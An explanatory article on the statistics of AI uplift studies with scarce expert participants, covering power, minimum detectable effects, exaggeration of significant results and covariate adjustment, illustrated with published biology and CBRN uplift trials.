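# Statistical designs for AI uplift studies when qualified participants are scarce

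## What is an uplift study, and why are suitable participants scarce?

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In the usual design, researchers give the system to one group of participants, have a second group do the same work without it, and compare the results. They have run such studies on programming, legal work, customer service and medicine, and on the planning and laboratory steps behind a biological weapon. AI developers and governments use the results when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. When a study is about specialists, only a few dozen suitable people may be available, and the usual design can then detect only very large effects. Other designs, many of them from medicine, are meant to get more evidence from each participant.

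Uplift means the change in human performance that access to AI causes, relative to a stated comparison. The change can be zero or negative, although the word suggests an improvement. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer but keep it because people in AI policy have settled on it.

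An uplift study should state what the AI is being compared with, because the result depends on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices worked with Beam, a new AI model, and ten with Kimi K3, an existing one. Nobody worked without AI. This design can help answer the trial's intended question, whether releasing Beam would add to the help people can already get, but it does not show what either model adds to an internet search. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, a claim that would need a group without AI or at least some outside point of comparison.

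### The simplest design

Suppose an agency wants to know whether an AI model helps virologists find the faults in a failed laboratory protocol. It recruits 40 virologists and randomly assigns 20 to each of two arms. An arm is a group of participants, or a set of sessions, under one condition. One arm can use the AI model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. This is a parallel-group design, in which each participant works in only one condition and the agency compares the groups.

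Assigning the virologists to arms by lottery allows a causal conclusion because the draw does not depend on their skill, experience or motivation. Any differences between the arms before the work begins are therefore due to chance, but with 20 people per arm, those differences can still be substantial.

Keeping the second arm from using AI takes some enforcement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices in which 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools. The conclusions were the same when the analysts excluded those four.

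Graders then score the work without knowing who had AI. Participants themselves always know, since nobody can chat with an AI system unawares, and their expectations may affect how they perform. Blind grading removes only the graders' share of the bias, and even that needs care. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had staff delete phrases such as "the LLM told me" from participants' plans before the graders saw them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

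If the virologists with AI average 62 points out of 100 and those without it average 54, the estimated uplift is 8 points. Whether to believe this estimate depends on a few statistical quantities.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation (SD) | The typical spread of scores | Virologists in the same arm typically land about 15 points from its average, so the SD is 15 and an uplift of 8 points is 0.53 SD |
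| Standard error | The typical distance between an estimate and the true value, owing to chance | The estimate of 8 points has a standard error of 4.7 points |
| Confidence interval | A range from a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated trials | The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points |
| False-positive rate | How often a procedure reports an effect when there is none | At a rate of 5%, about 5 in 100 trials of a useless AI model would report an effect |
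| Power | The probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists | With 80% power for a 10-point effect, about 80 in 100 trials would detect it |
| Prior | A probability distribution that states what someone believes about a quantity before the new data | "Probably between 0 and 10 points, most likely 5" |

The standard error of the difference comes from the spread and the size of the arms:

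SE = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 4.7

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it includes both a slight hindrance to virologists and a benefit of more than one SD, so the agency has learned little. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people, 160 virologists instead of 40. A stricter false-positive rate requires even more participants. The usual rate is 5%, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for novel causal claims.

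### Why experts run short

In an uplift study, an expert is a participant with the rare qualification that the study's question requires. Depending on the study, this could be a virologist, a malware analyst or a practising lawyer.

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation RAND, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running these studies. They discussed 16 studies, six on biology and seven concerned at least partly with worst-case misuse. All but one were randomized trials with at least two arms. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Most teams recruited whoever was available, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

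The 16 studies also cover participants who are not specialists, so their median size of 110 is not typical of specialist studies. The median probably also underrepresents the small trials that developers run before a release, because only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of CBRN misuse. The largest group of experts in any of them was 50, in a trial by OpenAI. Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 had 30. Several others had ten or fewer people in each arm, experts or not.

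The practitioners described recruitment as a central limit on how far their results apply outside the study. Part of the difficulty is that a team must approach and check many more people than it can use. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. The team checked each registrant's coursework, citizenship, and military and organisational ties by hand. This left 527 usable participants, fewer than 8 for every 100 people invited. These participants were novices, and in most domains they needed little more than one college course in the subject to qualify. At the same yield, a study that needs 40 specialists would have to invite more than 500, and for some laboratory techniques a country may not have 500 competent people. Personal approaches have a higher yield but don't remove the problem. Paskov and colleagues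 contacted 53 practitioners about a one-hour interview, and 16 took part.

The work takes far longer than an hour. Participants in the Amazon study planned for six hours on the first day, and a third of them came back for another four. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, ran to 39 sessions, and 25 people left early or missed too many. A virologist with a laboratory to run seems unlikely to sign up for 39 sessions.

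Qualified participants are also expensive. One of the interviewed practitioners, who had studied AI in legal work, recruited law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly". Even novices can be expensive on long tasks. One biology study paid people with programming skills $50 an hour, and at that rate a 13-hour task costs $650 per person. Specialists would cost a multiple of that.

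Studies also need experts as graders, which leaves fewer to take part when the specialty is small. The Amazon study had no expert participants but needed 67 expert graders, many of whom had a doctorate in the relevant field or were close to one. Requiring familiarity with AI narrows the pool further. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in people who had never used such tools, but possibly a good deal in the same people six months later. A study of experts therefore ideally needs people who know both the field and the tool, and some of them now refuse to work without AI.

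Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit real attackers, however large the study's budget. They have to use students, professionals or domain experts instead, whose motives and constraints differ from those of someone who means to do harm. This difference would remain even if a team found 200 willing virologists.

Paskov and colleagues class recruitment among the problems already familiar from trials in other fields, for which standard remedies remain largely adequate. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to borrow designs from medicine, though the classification is the team's judgement rather than a test result.

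### Can novices or students stand in for experts?

The obvious way around the shortage is to study people who are easier to find, such as novices. Novices will do the task worse than experts, but an uplift study estimates the difference AI makes, so they can stand in for experts if AI changes both groups' performance by about the same amount. For example, law students who write much worse briefs than lawyers could still give the right estimate, though writing nearly as well as lawyers would not guarantee it.

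The most informative novice study on this point comes from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, typically did one task in one condition. The study used AI models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

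Accuracy was about 5% among controls and over 17% among novices with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The effect is large by either measure, but it varied by task. On a long virology task for which all participants received the key scientific paper, those without AI scored 0.58 and those with it scored 0.53, a difference well within chance.

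For some task sets the team also had scores from experts who had worked without AI. Two of them show what the study can and cannot tell about experts:

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Experts with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | no data |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | no data |

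Novices with AI beat unaided experts on both, and on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. Measuring expert uplift requires the last column, which is empty and can't be inferred from the other three. Experts might gain less than novices because they already know part of what the AI model would tell them, or more because they ask better questions and catch its mistakes. The second possibility is plausible because the AI models working alone outscored the novices using them on many of the tasks, so the novices left much of the available help unused.

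There is little evidence from trials with both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against applying results from novices to experts, and gives an example in which AI helps novices a lot and experts not at all. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, the experts instead gained more. Their accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.25 for the students. The effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance, and researchers cannot safely assume which group gains more.

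Results for novices do not carry over reliably to other tasks, either. The laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete its tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this with the result of Zhang and colleagues and suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

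Some researchers recruit novices by choice. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with substantial training. They argue that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but this is mistaken for a randomized comparison, because existing ability is present in both arms and cancels out on average. They also argue, more soundly, that most developers' safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which leaves out experts. A rough calculation also suggests that few potential attackers would be experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, and the expected number among its 200,000 biology PhDs would be 0.2.

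One argument for studying experts is that their attempts are more likely to succeed, which a count of potential attackers does not reflect. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. Studying experts may also give earlier warning. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so a model that is getting better at biology should help them before it helps beginners, and a policy that waits for novices to succeed would react late. This prediction is plausible, but testing it would require running the same trial on both groups over several generations of models.

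Both camps can be right because they are asking different questions. A novice study tests whether AI brings untrained people up to a dangerous level, and an expert study tests whether it removes the obstacles that still stop trained people. If a model helps only with a difficult step late in a laboratory procedure, novices would fail long before that step and show no uplift, while an expert who had been stuck there would get through. A model that explains the basics well would produce uplift in novices but not in experts. So a novice study can't establish how much AI helps experts, whether it finds no effect or a large one.

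Students still have one clear use in a study of experts, which is to test the tasks, instructions and scoring before any expert spends time on them. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI agents for the same purpose.

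## What can a trial with a few dozen experts detect?

A parallel-group trial with 10 experts per arm reliably detects only effects of about 1.25 SD or more. With 25 per arm, the limit is about 0.8 SD. These limits are minimum detectable effects, calculated from the standard error. A minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%.

A test at the usual 5% level reports an effect when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell-shaped distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The two numbers add up to 2.8, which gives

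minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In the agency's trial of 40 virologists, the standard error was 4.7 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 13 points out of 100. If the AI model raised scores by 8 points, the trial would fail to detect the effect about 60% of the time.

| Experts in the two arms | Minimum detectable effect (formula) | Exact value for a t-test | Share of unaided experts whom the average expert with AI would outscore |
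| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 and 6 | 1.40 SD | 1.49 SD | 92% |
| 10 and 10 | 1.25 SD | 1.32 SD | 89% |
| 20 and 20 | 0.89 SD | 0.91 SD | 81% |
| 25 and 25 | 0.79 SD | 0.81 SD | 79% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.56 SD | 0.57 SD | 71% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.40 SD | 0.40 SD | 65% |

The formula slightly overstates a small trial's ability to detect effects because it treats the SD as known. In practice, researchers estimate the SD from the same few people, and the t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, accounts for this by using a higher threshold. With 10 people per arm, the estimated effect has to exceed 2.10 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be statistically significant.

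Splitting participants unevenly between arms reduces what a trial can detect. A trial with 18 experts, 12 in one arm and 6 in the other, is only as informative as one with 16 split evenly. Adding more AI users would not help much, because with six people in the comparison arm, the minimum detectable effect stays above 1.14 SD however large the AI arm becomes.

The formula can be rearranged to give the sample size needed per arm, which is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect in SDs. Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD takes about 64 experts per arm, and detecting one of 0.2 SD takes nearly 400. All of this assumes a false-positive rate of 5%. At the stricter rate of 0.5%, the multiplier rises from 2.8 to 3.65, and the minimum detectable effect with 10 experts per arm rises to 1.63 SD.

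When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic, and that trial had 8 to 10 people per group.

The SD in the formula includes all the differences between participants that have nothing to do with AI, and these can be large. Walsh (2024) describes a RAND study in which teams of three planned a fictional biological attack, some with a chatbot. Partway through, RAND added a team with a lot of experience with language models, and it scored almost twice as high on average as the comparable teams. The RAND researchers concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. When participants differ this much, even a useful AI model can have a small effect measured in SDs.

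### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

The dispute over the statistics in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) could recur with any small study, even though GPT-4 is long out of date. The trial had 100 participants, of whom 50 were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 were students. A random half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. Everyone did five written tasks, and graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4 scored each answer on a 10-point scale for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the tasks.

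Completeness also rose, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no difference in time taken or perceived difficulty, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

That verdict depended on the correction for multiple comparisons, which left none of the differences significant. OpenAI ran one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement, on five measures for each of five tasks in each of two groups, making 50 tests. At the 5% level, 50 tests of a useless model would produce two or three false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, each had to pass at 0.1% instead of 5%, which raises the minimum detectable effect with 25 participants per arm from 0.70 SD to 1.11 SD. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that a single test of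 total accuracy, with no correction, would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that this single test was the right one. He wrote that the study's purpose was to find out whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for searching data without a clear hypothesis. He added that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32.

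Marcus is right that a study with one main question needs no correction for the others, but the researchers have to name that question in advance. Picking total accuracy after seeing 50 results is a way of fishing for a significant one, so Marcus asked for a larger follow-up with one preregistered test. His coin-flip argument is weaker because the same 25 people did all five tasks. If random assignment happened to put stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, all five results would tend to favor that arm.

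The footnote also allows a rough reconstruction, if it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points and that gain only just passed a one-sided test. The standard error would then be about 0.52 points, the effect about half an SD, and the 95% interval roughly −0.2 to 1.9 points. The top of that interval is an increase of nearly two points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to call mild. On these assumptions, "at most" is wrong, although "mild" might fairly describe the estimate.

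OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that common statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. A developer could therefore accept more false positives. With a one-sided false-positive rate of 20%, a trial with 25 participants per arm has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.48 SD, but one in five models that provide no uplift would test positive.

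The apparent gap between experts' and students' uplift is even less certain than the uplift in either group, because it is a difference between two differences and combines the errors of all four arms. With 25 people per arm, experts' uplift would have to exceed students' by 1.12 SD for the study to detect the gap reliably.

### Outcomes that are either success or failure

Some studies count successes instead of averaging scores, which usually makes small samples less informative. Marcus noted that on one of OpenAI's tasks, 4 of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and only 1 of 25 without it, a fourfold difference. But if GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the same arm about 35% of the time. With 10 people per arm and no successes in the comparison arm, at least 5 of the 10 with AI must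 succeed for the difference to be significant on a two-sided Fisher's exact test.

A result of no successes at all is easy to over-read. If each expert has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 10 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so 0 successes in 10 people is compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 26%. The bound shrinks slowly:

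| People tested, none successful | Highest success rate compatible with the result (one-sided 95%) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A quick approximation for larger samples is 3 divided by the number of people.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a trial in which ten biologists with PhDs each had up to 16 hours and the model's help to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided that a single such plan would be a notable sign of capability. But if 10% of such biologists could produce one with the model's help, a trial of ten would still find none 35% of the time.

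Anthropic had more evidence than the count of successes, because the graders also found technical gaps in even the best plans. Ten plans that all fall far short are better evidence than ten near misses, though both give a count of zero successes.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Small trials can miss real effects, and when they do detect one, they usually overestimate it. Suppose AI raises experts' performance by 0.5 SD and a trial has 10 people per arm. The standard error is 0.45 SD, so an estimated benefit must exceed 0.88 SD to be statistically significant, and any significant benefit is overstated by at least three quarters. The trial has about 20% power, and its significant estimates of a benefit average about 1.13 SD, more than twice the true effect.

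Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed that researchers calculate this risk for their own designs. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which in an uplift study would mean reporting that a helpful model hinders people, or the reverse. For a trial with 10 per arm, the normal approximation gives:

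| True effect | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 SD | 7% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 0.5 SD | 20% | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 1.0 SD | 61% | 1.3 | almost none |

Statistically significant results can exaggerate the true effect or get its sign wrong. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. At 80% power, significant estimates overstate the true effect by only 12% on average.

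The problem remains even in a large sample if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The result was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points, but other research on sex ratios made even a 1-point difference implausible. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would average eight times the true difference in size and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

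The calculation requires a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is the number in doubt. Outside evidence on uplift is scarce and quickly becomes outdated, so a range of assumed effects, as in the table, reflects the uncertainty better than a single value.

In *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), the philosopher Deborah Mayo accepts that an estimate exaggerates if good evidence shows the true value is lower, but she argues that the study's power does not show this. Her objection is fair, because if an AI model really improves experts' work by 2 SD, a trial with 10 per arm will almost always detect the improvement and will hardly overstate it. A significant result from a small study is therefore suspect only to the extent that large effects are implausible.

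Gelman himself (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools directly, because he does not want to summarize results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the original article had recommended the calculation quite forcefully, both before and after data collection.

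Still, Gelman's reason suggests that a developer should publish every estimate with its interval, whether or not it is significant. The exaggeration arises because people pay attention to significant estimates and ignore the rest. If all the estimates from a well-run randomized trial are published, they are right on average.

### The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview

The card for Claude Mythos Preview also reports a trial with a comparison group. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defence, wrote a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. The trial tested only the written protocols, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would still be hard to carry out.

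Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each marking an error that would by itself make the procedure fail. Six people worked with only the internet, ten with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times without a human. For comparison, Anthropic included an earlier trial in which ten people used Claude Opus 4.5 and eleven used only the internet.

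Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. The five runs without a human averaged 4.0. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. The Mythos Preview average of 4.3 was well above Anthropic's current benchmark of fewer than 1.8, though it would have met the benchmark of 4.5 that the company used for Opus 4.5.

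All participants had 16 hours for the task, but those with Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had to fit them into three days, while both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four. Anthropic mentions this as a possible cause of differences, and an earlier result suggests that it could matter. The Opus 4.5 card reports that a comparison group with four days scored higher than one from a previous trial with two days. The two groups were different people, so the extra time may not be the whole explanation.

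The group sizes support some of the possible comparisons much better than others:

| Comparison | People | Reported result | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview and internet only | 12 and 6 | Significantly better protocols with Mythos Preview | 1.4 SD |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 12 and 10 | 2.3 fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview | 1.2 SD |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 10 and 10 | 1.0 more critical failures with Opus 4.6 | 1.25 SD |
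| Uplift from Mythos Preview and uplift from Opus 4.5, each against its own comparison group | 12 and 6, 10 and 11 | None | 1.9 SD |

The statistically significant advantage over the internet is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview helps biologists with this task, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain. With groups of 12 and 6 people, the 95% interval extends about one SD to each side of the estimate, so an estimate of 1.5 SD would be compatible with a moderate benefit of about 0.5 SD or an enormous one of about 2.5 SD. If the true effect were only 0.5 SD, the trial would have had 17% power to detect it, and a significant estimate would on average be 2.5 times the true effect.

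For a decision about releasing a new model, the comparison with its predecessor may matter more, but the evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic reports that protocols were better on average with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but does not call the difference significant. The difference of 2.3 critical failures would be significant if the SD within each group were below about 2.6 failures. The Opus 4.6 group also seems to come from an earlier trial, since Anthropic had already published the same average of 6.6 failures in that model's system card. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to the two models, and the groups may have differed in skill from the start.

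Comparing the two older models shows how noisy such averages are. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model to date, yet the people who used it had one more critical failure on average than those who used Opus 4.5. The shorter time window, a less skilled group or chance could each explain this. A trial with 10 people per group can't distinguish between these explanations, and the results don't show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

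Measuring each model's uplift against its own comparison group, as Anthropic did in the Opus 4.5 card, avoids unequal time windows but adds error from four groups instead of two. Comparing the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 trials this way would reliably detect a difference in uplift only if it were nearly 2 SD. Groups of this size are also unlikely to resolve small differences in Anthropic's reported ratios of model-assisted scores to comparison-group scores, such as 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4.

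Even with only 12 people, the trial gives fairly strong evidence that biologists like these, working under these conditions, did not reach the benchmark of 1.8 failures with Mythos Preview. So small a sample is enough here because the comparison is between one group's average and a fixed number. Even if the SD were as large as 3 failures, the average of 4.3 would have a standard error of about 0.9, and the benchmark would lie almost three standard errors below it.

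Anthropic's later trials have been smaller. In June 2026, Anthropic no longer listed the virology protocol trial among its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5, the next model of this class. It reported a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three used only the internet. The minimum detectable effect for that trial is 1.9 SD by the formula and 2.2 SD by exact calculation.

The company also paired six biologists with AI specialists for a task in plant pathology. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if generalists and specialists were equally good to begin with, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Nobody did the task without AI, so the exercise could not measure the specialists'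 advantage without the model.

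## How can each expert's session yield more information?

Halving the SD helps as much as recruiting four times as many people, because the minimum detectable effect is proportional to the SD. A short test beforehand can account for some of the differences in skill between experts, and averaging scores from extra graders can reduce the effect of disagreements about the same piece of work. A team can also keep the information that is lost when hours of an expert's work are scored as a single pass or fail.

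### Counting steps instead of successes

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that AI raises everyone's score by the same small amount. A team that records only who passed then needs more people to detect the effect, especially if few of them pass:

| What the team records | People needed to match 100 people with full scores |
| --- | --- |
| One of five grades, all equally common | About 110 |
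| Pass or fail, half pass | About 160 |
| Pass or fail, 10% pass | About 290 |
| Pass or fail, 6% pass | About 400 |

The laboratory trial with 153 novices had this problem. The nonprofit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025. It cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its leaders for METR, which evaluates AI models. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

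Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) managed this. Two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher success rate. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the 6.6% rate observed without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

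*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports finer measures, which were more informative:

| Measure | Internet only | With AI | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | Risk ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Average time to complete cell culture | 39.3 days | 33.3 days | 6.0 days faster (1.0 to 11.1) |
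| Core tasks, Bayesian model | | | Risk ratio 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, Bayesian model | | | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The average times count people who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days. Otherwise, the comparison would include only those who finished, and AI might affect who finishes.

The Bayesian model combines all five tasks. It includes a skill level for each participant and assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. On a logarithmic scale, its interval for the core tasks is about half as wide as the simple analysis's. Narrowing the interval that much would otherwise take nearly four times as many participants. Some of that precision comes from the model's assumptions rather than from data, and the analysts chose the model after the trial. Even so, the result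 makes a very large average benefit from mid-2025 AI unlikely.

The team also divided four of the tasks into steps, and at 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counts towards the first four, so the 22 comparisons largely repeat one another. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 also depends on where the team set the steps. For virus production, the pre-registered halfway mark was five times as strict as the nearest step in the later analysis, and 13% of each arm reached the stricter mark.

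Partial-progress scores can also mislead when the last step is the hard one. In DNA assembly, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, which 16% of its members completed, compared with 18% in the other arm. A score that counts steps equally would still show a benefit from AI. If the worry is that AI removes one late obstacle for experts, the score should give that obstacle most of the weight.

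Task design affects how much data each person provides. Active Site's participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so many provided little or no data on the later task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. In a study of virologists, the team could give everyone a correct result from the first stage before they start the second. The team would then learn about every stage from every expert, but it could no longer directly observe how many would complete the whole chain.

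### Adjusting for skill measured beforehand

Some virologists would outscore others whichever arm they were in. If every participant takes a short test before the trial, an analyst can use the results to predict final scores, then compare the arms by how far people land above or below their predictions. When the test and the final score have a correlation of r, this leaves

variance after adjustment = (1 − r²) × variance before adjustment

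A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance and therefore the number of participants needed. Weak correlations achieve very little because r enters the formula squared. For the agency's trial, in which 40 virologists' scores had an SD of 15 points, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Experts needed for the original power | Minimum detectable effect with all 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 13.3 points |
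| 0.2 | 38 | 13.0 points |
| 0.5 | 30 | 11.5 points |
| 0.7 | 20 | 9.5 points |
| 0.8 | 14 | 8.0 points |

Published trials rarely reach a correlation of 0.7. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eight large social-science experiments in which adjustment reduced variance by a median of about 25%, equivalent to r = 0.5. In 50 medical trials, the median reduction was 13% for numerical outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes.

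The best baseline measure is probably a short sample of the same kind of work, done without AI before anyone knows which arm the participant is in. Credentials may predict performance less well. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience did not predict success at cell culture, but scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did. The odds of success were 1.9 times as high for each additional standard deviation in score. However, participants took this test at the end of the study, so the trial could not have used it as a baseline.

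Adjustment adds variance in very small trials, because the analyst must estimate the relationship between test and outcome from the same few people. With 20 experts in total, adjusting for one useless measure increases the variance by about 6%, and adjusting for five increases it by about 42%. A single measure must correlate with the outcome at about 0.24 or more to reduce the variance overall. Arbour and colleagues' guarantee that adjustment "does no harm" applies to large samples, and the smallest of their real experiments had 600 people. A team with 20 experts should pick one strong measure in advance.

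The test can also guide the random assignment. The agency could rank its 40 virologists by test score, pair neighbours and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joins which arm. This stratified assignment prevents the strongest virologists from all landing in one arm. The analysis has to account for the pairs, or its intervals will be too wide. Active Site also stratified, but by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to manage laboratory space. The gain in precision was probably small.

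Drug developers sometimes replace the single test with a prognostic score, a prediction of how each patient would do without the new treatment. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) describes PROCOVA, a method developed at the company Unlearn.AI. A model trained on patients in earlier trials predicts an outcome for each new patient, and the analyst adjusts for that prediction. The prediction may summarise dozens of characteristics, but the new trial has to estimate only one relationship, between the prediction and the actual outcome. Schuler and colleagues estimate that the method could realistically reduce the number of participants needed by 10% to 30%. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification* (2022) proposes sorting patients into bands by their score.

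In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency accepts the method for numerical outcomes in sufficiently large trials, but warns that complex models can look more accurate on their training data than they will be in a new trial. According to minutes published by the drug-industry statisticians' federation EFSPI (2026), regulators at a May 2026 meeting expressed some doubt that companies should use such adjustments to reduce sample sizes at all, partly because trials must also establish safety. That objection matters less for uplift studies. A bigger obstacle is that a prognostic score needs records of many comparable experts doing similar tasks without AI, and nobody has collected these for most specialties.

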